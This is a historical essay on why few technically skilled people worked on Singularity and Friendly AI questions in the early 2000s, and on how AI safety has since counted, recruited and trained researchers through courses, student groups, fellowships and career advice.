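# Why few technically skilled people worked on Singularity questions in the early 2000s, and how AI safety has tried to recruit and train researchers since

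## The Singularity groups of the early 2000s and the people in them

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Part of it grew out of a few small internet groups whose members, around 2000, expected people to build machines smarter than humans within decades. They published plans, founded an institute and appealed for programmers and researchers, but almost nobody with research training joined them. Since the 2010s, AI safety organisations have run courses, fellowships and hiring rounds to recruit such people.

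### The terms

The early groups called their subject the Singularity, the hoped-for or feared point at which smarter-than-human intelligence exists and change becomes hard to predict. In 1993, the novelist Vernor Vinge had forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. AI was only one possible route. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin for supporters of the Singularity Institute, also listed brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and the emulation of scanned brains on computers.

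Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design. It would start out less capable than a person and rewrite parts of itself, and each new version would be better at finding the next improvement, until the machine passed human level. Friendly AI, with a capital F, was the early name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for outsiders, defines it as an AI whose actions are beneficial to humanity on the whole.

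A single machine could fit all three descriptions, and the Singularity Institute wanted such a machine. Emerson described its aim as the world's first "artificial general intelligence; a Friendly 'seed AI.'"

### The mailing lists and the institute

The groups met by email, at first on the Extropians list. Extropians were transhumanists, people who hold that humanity should use technology to outgrow its biological limits. In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nineteen-year-old self-taught AI theorist, announced a smaller list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised the Extropians for their intelligence but repeated members' frequent complaints that the list discussed too little of what to do now, that nobody in the discussion had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor.

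Yudkowsky, then the movement's most active recruiter, vetted each applicant to the new list, hoping to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He thought the existing supporters were "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money", and was ready to admit any millionaire with a passing interest.

The SL4 mailing list followed, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate comfortably. SL4 had moderators, and a February 2002 announcement, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, explained that the list preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". SL4's website described the chat room as "sometimes newbie-friendly", in contrast to the mailing list, and beginners mostly continued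 to take their questions to the Extropians.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Timelines gives the date as 27 July, but a 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute gives 22 July. According to the same article, Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky had met on the Extropians list. The institute announced its tax-exempt status as a charity in April 2001.

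### The Plan to Singularity

On New Year's Day 2000, nearly seven months before the founding, Yudkowsky posted a book-length strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), to the lists. His target for a seed AI was 2010, and preferably 2005. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, to produce weapons able to wipe out humanity. He guessed that nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010 and that AI would take until 2020 if nobody intervened, so he thought somebody had to bring AI forward by about ten years.

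Yudkowsky thought AI was the easiest technology to speed up. In a message to the Extropians list in September 1999, he had argued that it took only "a desktop computer, a compiler, and an excellent mind", whereas quantum computing needed an expensive laboratory. Volunteers could help with AI in a way they couldn't with any other Singularity technology. The plan was therefore for a small core team to write an AI architecture and release the code for anyone to use and improve. The first product would be a tool that made software cheaper to write, and an industry would grow up around it, as one had around the free operating system Linux. Outside programmers would supply much of the labour and many of the ideas.

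For the first stage, Yudkowsky wanted founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers". From his experience with an earlier website, he roughly estimated that at most one reader in 1,000 would actually help, but he hoped for ten times that rate from an audience already used to such ideas. He estimated that supporting two developers, himself included, would cost about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He thought full-time contributors should get a salary where funds allowed, since asking for sacrifices would use up their commitment. He was very reluctant to run the institute himself and asked readers to suggest somebody better suited.

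He wrote that building a mind would take more genius than any earlier breakthrough, and that the people who could do it were more likely to be in cognitive science or programming than in academic AI, which he thought was crippled by old ideologies. But the plan did not rely on finding any of them, because he believed the design ideas he already had would be enough.

Soon after the founding, Yudkowsky marked much of the document obsolete. He now thought that a private research team could design a seed AI with fewer resources, and that the industry might be unnecessary. This change removed most of the ways newcomers could have contributed. Under the January plan, a competent programmer with free evenings could have improved the shared code, but a closed team had no obvious use for someone like that.

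Messages from that September fit this reading. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber to the Extropians list, told Yudkowsky that the leader of such a project must learn to motivate and enrol people. He disagreed, pointing to how little he expected the seed AI project to cost in total. Brian Atkins, signing as the institute's director, wrote that John Smart, who ran a separate website on the Singularity, was handling the spread of ideas and eventual conferences.

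### From building fast to building safely

Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian, asked in September 2000 whether the institute meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to exercise a belief system. "Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence."

Work on safety began inside that project. By October 2000 Yudkowsky was trading comments on Friendly AI with Ben Goertzel, who was developing his own AI system, and in June 2001 the institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length account of the design features a benevolent AI would need. According to *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's site that spring, SIAI was analysing Friendly AI and had begun to urge other projects to adopt it, while its long-term purpose was still to build the first seed AI itself. The institute treated work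 on the Singularity and work on safety as one job, so a recruit in 2001 could not have chosen between them.

The order of work changed later. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls realizing in late 2002 that his 1997 proposals would have ended in disaster, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. Until then, he writes, he had assumed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would come and would be too smart to go wrong. He decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code. By his account, this admission lowered his status, because other AGI builders and lay audiences gave credit for running code, or at least for a project that lacked only funding, and had no category for someone still trying to work out how to build AGI safely.

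This memory was written down six years later. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to his autobiographical posts, dates the last step to 2003. The institute's actions fit this account. According to Timelines, in 2003 it cancelled Flare, the programming language it had been developing for its AI. A year later Emerson announced a policy of not starting any project that might threaten humanity's existence until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for everyone.

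Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, disputed the new order of work in a comment under the 2008 essay. He argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that started with safety was unlikely to build AGI first. If he was right, safety researchers needed to work close to the people building AGI.

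The institute's stated mission moved slowly toward safety, according to the wordings Timelines has collected from its tax returns. The earliest, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", covers 2000 to 2006, but it is weak evidence about July 2000 because an organisation files its return after the year it covers. The 2007 version added support for a research community. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematical research, with the mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Even then it kept the option of building such an intelligence "as necessary". A later wording, quoted in the EA Forum's article on MIRI, mentions only formal tools for making other people's systems safer and more reliable. The ambition to build a seed AI had dropped away, and the concern behind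 Friendly AI became part of the wider field of AI safety.

Several people around SL4 pursued AGI as a business. Goertzel's company Webmind collapsed in early 2001. He went on to Novamente, which also appealed for recruits, and served as SIAI's director of research from 2007 to 2010. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, started Adaptive A.I. in 2001. Programmers drawn to the Singularity could seek work at these companies as well as at the institute, though the companies were founded to build AGI, not to make it safe.

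### "How to help create a singularity"

On 27 April 2001, Mitchell (2001) posted *How to help create a singularity* to the Extropians list. Mitchell was thinking of learning a programming language but had found C hard to master. The post asked for advice on whether another language would suit a novice better, whether it was worth trying to catch up with the cutting edge when it moved so fast, and whether there were ways to help other than programming.

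Adrian Tymes replied within four hours but didn't answer the question. Tymes wrote that it kept coming up on the list, and reported asking it too within the past year or so. Tymes added that it might belong on the list's FAQ page, but the page was down, with a notice saying it would return "towards the end of December", apparently of the previous year.

Tymes had already gone further than Mitchell by offering to program part of Yudkowsky's system. Eight days earlier, in a thread called *Making HAL Your Pal*, Tymes wrote that Yudkowsky had asked for patience while he put his notes together, and that many months later, possibly more than a year, Tymes was still waiting. Yudkowsky answered the same day that work on Flare could not start until the institute had at least one full-time person to run it. SIAI had "a total of one full-time guy", Yudkowsky himself, and he was busy with Friendly AI.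 In the same message, he said he had spent about a week writing a paper with diagrams after Goertzel asked how to make Webmind Friendly, but the company then shut down.

Flare did get a project leader that July, Dmitriy Myshkin, but the project was dead within two years.

### Seven steps from hearing to hiring

People in AI safety often speak of a talent bottleneck, meaning that more suitable people would add more to the work than more money or ideas would. Tymes's case shows why a lack of staff does not prove that such a bottleneck exists. SIAI had almost no staff even though a willing programmer was available.

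A capable person has to get through seven steps before working on such a question for a living. They must hear of it, believe it, see a way to build a career on it, and be able to afford that career. A group must then accept, train and hire them. The table shows an imaginary set of people going through these steps. Only the rate of one helper per 1,000 readers comes from Yudkowsky; the other figures are invented.

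| Step | Starting case | Ten times the readers | One more salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of the question | 50,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Believe it and want to help | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Can build a career on it | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Can afford to | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Meet the group's standard | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Get training (2 places) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Get hired | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ten times the publicity brings in 45 more acceptable people, whom nobody has time to train, and doesn't increase the number hired. One more salary doubles the staff from one to two, but a third salary would go unspent until somebody could train a third recruit.

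The result depends on training and hiring having a fixed number of places. The steps from belief to acceptance let through a fixed share of the people who reach them, so more people going in means more coming out. If training and hiring worked the same way, ten times the readers would produce ten times the staff, and letting a larger share through any step would also add staff.

A higher hiring standard can also make talent the bottleneck, even if the group's budget and audience stay the same. Suppose the group accepts only one in a hundred of the people who can afford to join, instead of half. Ten candidates would then include an average of 0.1 acceptable people, so the salary would probably go unused. Ten times as many readers would produce one hire on average, while a second salary would produce none.

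## How many people have worked on AI safety

Between 2000 and 2005 the Singularity Institute had one paid researcher. By 2025, on the most detailed count, about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 more on AI policy, governance and advocacy. The 2025 figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count several people's part-time work as one person when it adds up to a full-time job.

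### The Singularity Institute's researchers, 2000 to 2005

The best evidence for the early years is the tax filings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Transparency and Financials* page lists one for every year from 2000 to 2022. A prospective donor went through the filings from 2002 onwards and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). They show that Yudkowsky received research grants from the institute from 2002 to 2005 and a salary after that. He is the only recipient of these grants named in the analysis.

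An earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, quotes the stated purpose of the grants as work of "unique relevance and value" to the Singularity, AI or Friendly AI. That wording covers both building a seed AI and making one safe, so even this one researcher may not have spent all his time on safety.

| Year | Paid researchers | Other researchers | How firm the count is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0 or 1 | 0 | Weak: inferred from the following year |
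| 2001 | 1 | 0 | Fairly firm: in April Yudkowsky wrote that he was the only full-time person |
| 2002 | 1 | 0 | Firm: tax filings |
| 2003 | 1 | 0 | Firm: tax filings |
| 2004 | 1 | 1 | Firm for the paid post, less so for the other |
| 2005 | 1 | 1 | Firm for the paid post, less so for the other |

The other researcher in the last two rows is Michael Wilson, a British software engineer. According to a November 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, which a blog reposted under the title *Yudkowsky*, the institute announced him as its second official researcher on 1 June 2004. Two weeks earlier, Emerson had written in a bulletin that the AI project had two confirmed team members, Yudkowsky and an unnamed second person. Nothing shows that the institute paid Wilson. The same bulletin includes thanks to a Michael Wilson for a $200 gift, so if this was the same man, he gave the institute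 money shortly before he joined.

Christian Rovner was not a researcher, and it is unclear whether he was a paid employee. According to the Wikipedia copy, he joined in 2002 as a full-time volunteer coordinator, but Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, was the institute's second full-time employee. These can both be true if Rovner was unpaid, and Emerson's bulletin lists him among the volunteers.

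The institute's paid staff grew, but in jobs other than research. In August 2005, Michael Anissimov, who had been advocacy director part-time, became the next full-time employee after Emerson. By then the institute had three full-time employees, only one of them a researcher.

Elsewhere, Ben Goertzel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard also published on the safety of smarter-than-human machines in these years, but each had other work. Nobody recorded their hours, so any world total can only be a guess, and two or three FTEs would be a generous guess.

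The number was still small in 2011. Notes from that February on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy (2011) list five people doing research or writing at the institute, not all of whom worked on the technical problem. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, and Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing papers for a conference on AGI.

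### The counts of 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese's 2022 estimate was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs). McAleese rounded both figures up from lists of organisations, which gave 277 technical FTEs (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical FTEs (range 41 to 203). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) raised the estimates to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

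McAleese listed organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research, calling the final number for each "an intuitive guess". The 2025 technical list has 70 organisations and 629 full-time-equivalent staff, 604 of them at organisations still active that year. The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with 31. About four-fifths of the organisations were founded in 2020 or later. Only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which dates from 2005, were founded before 2010.

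The non-technical figure is less reliable because many of the 49 organisations it covers also do other work. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for example, is counted as 25 FTEs, but one of its researchers told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The European AI Office, which opened in 2024, accounts for another 50. Some of the rise from 100 to 500 therefore comes from a broader list of organisations. But there was also real growth. McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed "AI governance" as an interest in 2022, and over 300 in 2025.

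### How fast the field has grown

If the number of technical FTEs went from 300 to 600 in three years, it grew each year by a factor of

2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26,

or about 26% a year. The unrounded totals, 277 and 604, give 30%.

McAleese's own estimate of the growth rate is lower, at 21%. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to estimates for every year from 2010 to 2025, and slow growth until about 2020 lowers the average. The method also overstates the number of researchers in the early years, because it assumes that each organisation always had as many staff as in 2025. The estimates therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. The same assumption would give the Singularity Institute ten researchers in 2000, when it had at most one.

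One reader who had been around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, while the model gave about 50. McAleese agreed that the figure was too high. Another reader pointed out that the new graph showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, where the 2022 version had shown fewer than 50. McAleese explained that the new list included more organisations, and that in the old model each organisation grew steadily from one person. The old model, which had lower starting figures, gave a growth rate of 28%.

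The assumption also affects the estimate of recent growth. The listed technical organisations that already existed in 2022 had a total of 386 staff in 2025. If they had the same number in 2022, growth to 604 people by 2025 was only 16% a year. This is probably too low, since some of those organisations will have hired after 2022. But 26% may be too high, because the 2022 list left out groups that already existed, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and the data don't allow a closer estimate.

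### Who the counts miss

McAleese accepts that the list of AI safety organisations misses people who do the same work under another name or only part of the time. A university researcher, for example, may study how to make language models behave reliably without calling it AI safety. One reader noted that the list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that call their work AI safety. It also leaves out most people still in training, and fellowships may train more than 2,000 people in 2026.

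Another reader tried to estimate the size of the gap. Each time McAleese revised the figures for past years, they went up, apparently because researchers later noticed people who had already been working for some time. The reader argued that if the same thing happens to the 2025 figure, the true number would be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But the change of model caused some of the earlier revisions, which weakens the argument.

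The AI companies are the largest source of uncertainty. McAleese counted 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, including only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Several readers thought these numbers were too small. Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts her count at about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It adds that OpenAI reportedly had around 200 and xAI two or three.

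McAleese's two lists together include 105 people at these four companies, counting policy staff. Replacing them with Olson's 373 would raise the total for the whole field from about 1,100 to about 1,370. But Mentat notes that "safety" is undefined in Olson's count, which could include people who test products for misuse or moderate content, whom McAleese would leave out. The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of more than ten, more likely because the definitions differ than because OpenAI suddenly hired many more people.

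Definitions probably also explain a jump in an older count, from the yearly *State of AI* report by the investors Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich. According to the Taipei Times (2022), the 2021 edition reported roughly 100 full-time safety researchers at the major AI laboratories, and the 2022 edition reported about 300 people working full-time on AI safety. The field is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so the later figure, which agrees with McAleese's, probably covers more than the laboratories.

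The highest recent estimate comes from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Its article *Loss of control*, on AI systems that seek power, suggests that 1,100 may be an undercount and that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, though not all on power-seeking AI. Qureshi (2026) repeated the estimate for the charity in February, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. Neither article lists the people or organisations included in the estimate, so it is a judgement about how much McAleese's list leaves out, and it covers a wider set of risks than that list.

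### Few in number, as a share, and for the task

In 2002, the field had one institute with one paid researcher, and a few other people wrote about AI safety in their spare time. By every recent count, the field now has hundreds of technical researchers. Hogarth called 300 "a very low number" in 2022, but someone entering the field that year had dozens of possible employers and colleagues.

Safety is still a small share of AI research, and that share may have stopped growing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than 100,000 people were working on AI capabilities in 2022. McAleese's 300 technical safety researchers equal at most 0.3% of that number. One reader of the 2025 post thought capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year. At that rate, Todd's 100,000 would have become 220,000 to 270,000 by 2025, and 600 safety researchers would equal 0.2 to 0.3%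 of that total. The number of safety researchers could therefore have doubled while their share fell slightly.

These percentages depend heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. McAleese thought Todd's figure was far too high for people who advance the state of the art, and a smaller total would make safety's share larger. Olson's 3.4% is more than ten times as high, but it is a share of everyone the companies employ, including people who do no research. The share is well above that of the early 2000s by any of these measures. Even if only 5,000 people in the world did AI research in 2002, which is probably too low, one safety researcher would have been 0.02% of them.

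It is harder to say whether the field is too small, because nobody knows how much work it will take to make AI safe. Qureshi considers the field far smaller than the risks warrant, and 80,000 Hours compares the field's few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity. That comparison shows only how society divides its effort.

A commenter on McAleese's post looked instead at technical projects that succeeded, estimating that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about 2,000. The commenter concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. The commenter also gave two extremes, the Apollo programme with around 400,000 people and the law of gravitation with only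 Newton. Compared with the genome and vaccine projects, 600 technical researchers are several times too few. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, so the field should aim higher than the comparison suggests.

All of this assumes that many people can divide the work between them, which the Singularity Institute didn't believe in 2004. Emerson's bulletin appealed for a core team to build a Friendly AI and asked for "the very best we can find", so by its own plan the institute was short of only a handful of people.

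## How technically able people came to hear of the question

In the early 2000s, a programmer or mathematician who did not already follow futurist debates had few ways to learn that anyone was trying to build a Friendly AI. The Singularity Institute had a website, and its supporters posted to the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists. Some also gave talks at futurist meetings. These channels mostly reached people who were already drawn to transhumanism.

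In April 2001 the institute had a burst of publicity. Adrian Tymes, the programmer still waiting for Yudkowsky's notes, urged him to use it. Tymes thought people able to build the system might get in touch over the next few days, and Yudkowsky could lose them if he took weeks to send the details. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, referred Tymes to SL4's archive, where members were discussing how the institute should handle the media. The archive would have been little help to a newcomer, since SL4 preferred not to explain the basics.

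### Summits, essays and a novel

The institute began to address a wider audience at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. A week later, *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* (LaBlogga, 2006) complained that people in the movement thought in isolation, shared no vocabulary and preferred theory to action. LaBlogga wanted an outreach organisation like nanotechnology's Foresight Institute, and thought the movement still had to work out who its audience was and what to tell them. The summits continued until 2012 and reached more people than the mailing lists did, but only those willing to spend a day or more on speculative technology.

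Yudkowsky's essays could reach people with no interest in the Singularity because many of them were about probability and common errors in reasoning. Readers who came for those subjects also came across the argument about AI. From late 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 the essays moved to a new community site, LessWrong.

He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a free online novel published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. Its hero investigates magic by scientific experiment. Readers learned little about AI safety directly from the novel, but some who enjoyed it went on to LessWrong.

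Years could pass before this affected a reader's career. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), collects the stories of several people now in the field. One of them, Ryan Kidd, co-leads MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors. Kidd read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school but didn't expect AGI soon until about 2020, when he came across the idea again through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

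### Muehlhauser's case for recruiting the young

By 2012 the institute had chosen young mathematicians and computer scientists as its audience. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, believed that Friendly AI needed researchers who could invent new mathematics. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser (2012) argued for seeking young people because they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, not yet entrenched in careers and "status games", and better at inventing new mathematics, since the mind declines with age.

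SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability, was the only proposal with a price, roughly $30,000. Muehlhauser also wanted to print the first chapters of HPMOR cheaply in Taiwan for leading mathematics and computer science departments, where he believed a surprisingly large share of people already read it. Promising students would receive *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of academic essays. With more money, the institute could sponsor events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and write up the open problems in Friendly AI. It could also build a network of mathematically able people to talk with recruits, so that anyone interested always had a "next person" to meet.

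The evidence that young people are more open is indirect. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them doing or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes AI safety. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of about 20, and on average thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. But many of the channels ran through universities, so students had more chances to hear of these ideas.

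Many older researchers had not come across the ideas. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 researchers about AI safety and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could mean that learning about the concepts makes people more concerned, or that unconcerned people don't read about the subject.

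Muehlhauser's point about careers was better supported. Two of the people in Asya's collection took time off from college to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A professor with a laboratory and doctoral students would find that much harder. But these stories come from people who stayed in the field, so they can't show how many students tried the same thing and left.

The claim about age and mathematics is the weakest of the three. One reader of Muehlhauser's post asked whether the institute would turn away the mathematical physicist Edward Witten, then 60. Muehlhauser replied that it would not, since aiming at young people didn't mean refusing older ones. Another reader summarised a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, in which mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of the peak, but the average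 quality of each contribution did not change with age. The same reader remembered other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive, and someone else noted that those studies used more recent data. Teaching and administration could also cause a fall in output. The argument applies only to safety work that needs new mathematics.

Readers also questioned the methods. One thought that unsolicited books would look like spam and make the institute seem like cranks, though others replied that this was less likely with a book from Oxford University Press. Another asked why SPARC should do better than established mathematics camps such as Ross and PROMYS, which had excellent teaching and more money, and whose students the institute could recruit when they were older. A commenter who evidently spoke for SPARC answered that the other camps did not teach the same things or put students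 in touch with "us". SPARC had no classes on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, so this contact was the main way it could lead anyone to AI safety.

Some young people had already heard of AI risk. A 20-year-old mathematics student commented on the post that they were worried about it and wanted to do research, and asked how to find out whether research was a realistic choice and what to study. Muehlhauser replied with an email address and a link to some suggestions. Another reader proposed a reading syllabus and an online group to work through it, suggesting that this might do as much good as SPARC for much less effort.

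### A book, career advice, student groups and courses

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, brought the argument to people who would not have read an internet forum. Someone gave a copy to Marius Hobbhahn, another of the people in Asya's collection, in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He started safety research on the side in 2022, seven years after hearing of the question, and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The book also reached people indirectly, through a popular post on the blog Wait But Why that drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

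80,000 Hours reaches people who want a useful career and may never have thought about AI. Some found its website by searching for careers that do good. In 2025 it decided to focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. In July 2026 it removed senior and mid-career roles unrelated to transformative AI from its job board but kept junior ones because they build useful experience, according to its article *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). Visitors who come for general advice are now more likely to come across the AI question.

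University groups draw people in through friendship as much as argument. Adam, one of the students who took time off for Redwood, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it would not come in his lifetime. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, made most of his close friends there and grew more worried as language models improved. He met Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, at one of the safety group's retreats. Max, the other student, had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming, but "had no idea anyone was working on it" until he met people in the field at college.

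These groups had most of their effect at a few universities. Rose and colleagues asked respondents to the 2020 survey how much various groups had increased the good they expected to do. The Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard groups together received 40 to 55% of the credit they gave to all groups, including those outside universities. Rose thought more impact might be possible at places such as Princeton and MIT.

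BlueDot Impact started as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, according to its *About us* page. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its free online courses, though some studied biosecurity. The total is about nine times the number of people McAleese counted in AI safety in 2025. Anyone with an internet connection can apply, so BlueDot can reach people far from the universities with strong student groups.

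BlueDot wants the field itself to grow as fast. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000 and the number needed by 2030 at 100,000. Over five years, this would require growth each year by a factor of

50^(1/5) ≈ 2.2,

or about 120% a year, several times the field's recent rate. BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, hasn't given up on selective recruitment either. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, he suggests that a fellow might try to win over one valuable group, such as elite military units or winners of mathematics olympiads.

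### What people in the field remember

The most direct evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which asked 217 respondents how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas (usually rationality or Bostrom's work on existential risk). Personal contact was the most common source. In 79 cases (36%), another person was involved in some way, such as a friend who recommended a website. No one was named by more than two respondents, so a few recruiters did not account for most of these introductions. The median respondent first heard of these ideas in 2015.

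In 2023 the funder surveyed 329 people who already worked on global catastrophic risks, including AI, or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. The table shows some of the influences in Asya's results.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
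| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| ESPR, a summer camp similar to SPARC | 7 | 2% |
| Online AI safety course (AGISF), later run by BlueDot | 5 | 2% |

The two surveys measured different things. Someone may first hear of AI risk from a blog and change career years later because of a student group. Such cases would raise the blog's share in the 2020 survey and the group's share in the 2023 survey. The small number for the online course is weak evidence about BlueDot today, since most of its participants came later. ESPR is a camp with few places, so it could not have influenced many respondents, and 2% may be a good result.

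Asya uses the 2023 results to argue for more recruitment. A researcher who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field for life adds almost a second career's worth of work, provided such people are easy enough to persuade. Asya thinks they are, because 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the funder supported. But the funder chose whom to invite, and nobody knows how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. Rose acknowledges a similar problem with the 2020 survey, which consists mainly of success stories and leaves out people the same channels drove away.

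### Whether strange messengers put experts off

*Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a 2010 LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics, raised this possibility early. The student had met many able people who the student thought should take existential risk more seriously, but most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The student argued that listeners who reject one of a speaker's claims come to dislike the whole subject, even if the speaker's other claims are true, and that their colleagues then avoid the subject for fear of being associated with it.

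The main example was Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. He had named Michael Vassar, the institute's president, as the person who would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and said he knew of nobody else who could take over his project. The student thought that listeners could not check such a claim and would hear it as a bid for status. The post concluded that donations to the institute probably did harm, and advised donors to withhold money until its staff took more care.

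By the student's account, two people at the institute had already disagreed. Carl Shulman accepted that the institute had done some damage but thought its overall effect on interest in existential risk was positive. Vassar apparently held that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting, though the student invited him to correct this. If Vassar did hold that view, it is a poor argument, because a busy expert can't examine every alarming claim and may sensibly use a speaker's overconfidence to decide which ones to ignore.

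The first commenter, a newcomer, thought the post was, if anything, an understatement. The commenter enjoyed contrarian ideas and found the case for existential risk made by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others convincing, but kept noticing "red flags". The main one was the recent treatment of a member called Roko, who had left the site after what the commenter called abuse. An outsider who knew only of that episode would reasonably suspect a cult. Others then checked LessWrong against published lists of the signs of a cult and reached opposite conclusions.

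One reader argued in defence that LessWrong existed partly to help people think carefully about ideas they would normally dismiss as absurd, but conceded that the site returned to the same few strange topics too often. Another reader answered that it would be better to practise on ideas that sound absurd but, unlike the Singularity, have plenty of data behind them.

Another complaint was that the effort depended too much on Yudkowsky, when no other field expected one person to solve its open problems. A commenter agreed that this was neither normal nor good, but said there was no field yet because too few people understood the problem. The commenter expected a visible improvement within ten years, which the field's later growth confirmed.

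In 2014 the student added a note to the post, writing that the concerns had been legitimate but were based on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, mattered less than the student had thought, and no longer applied.

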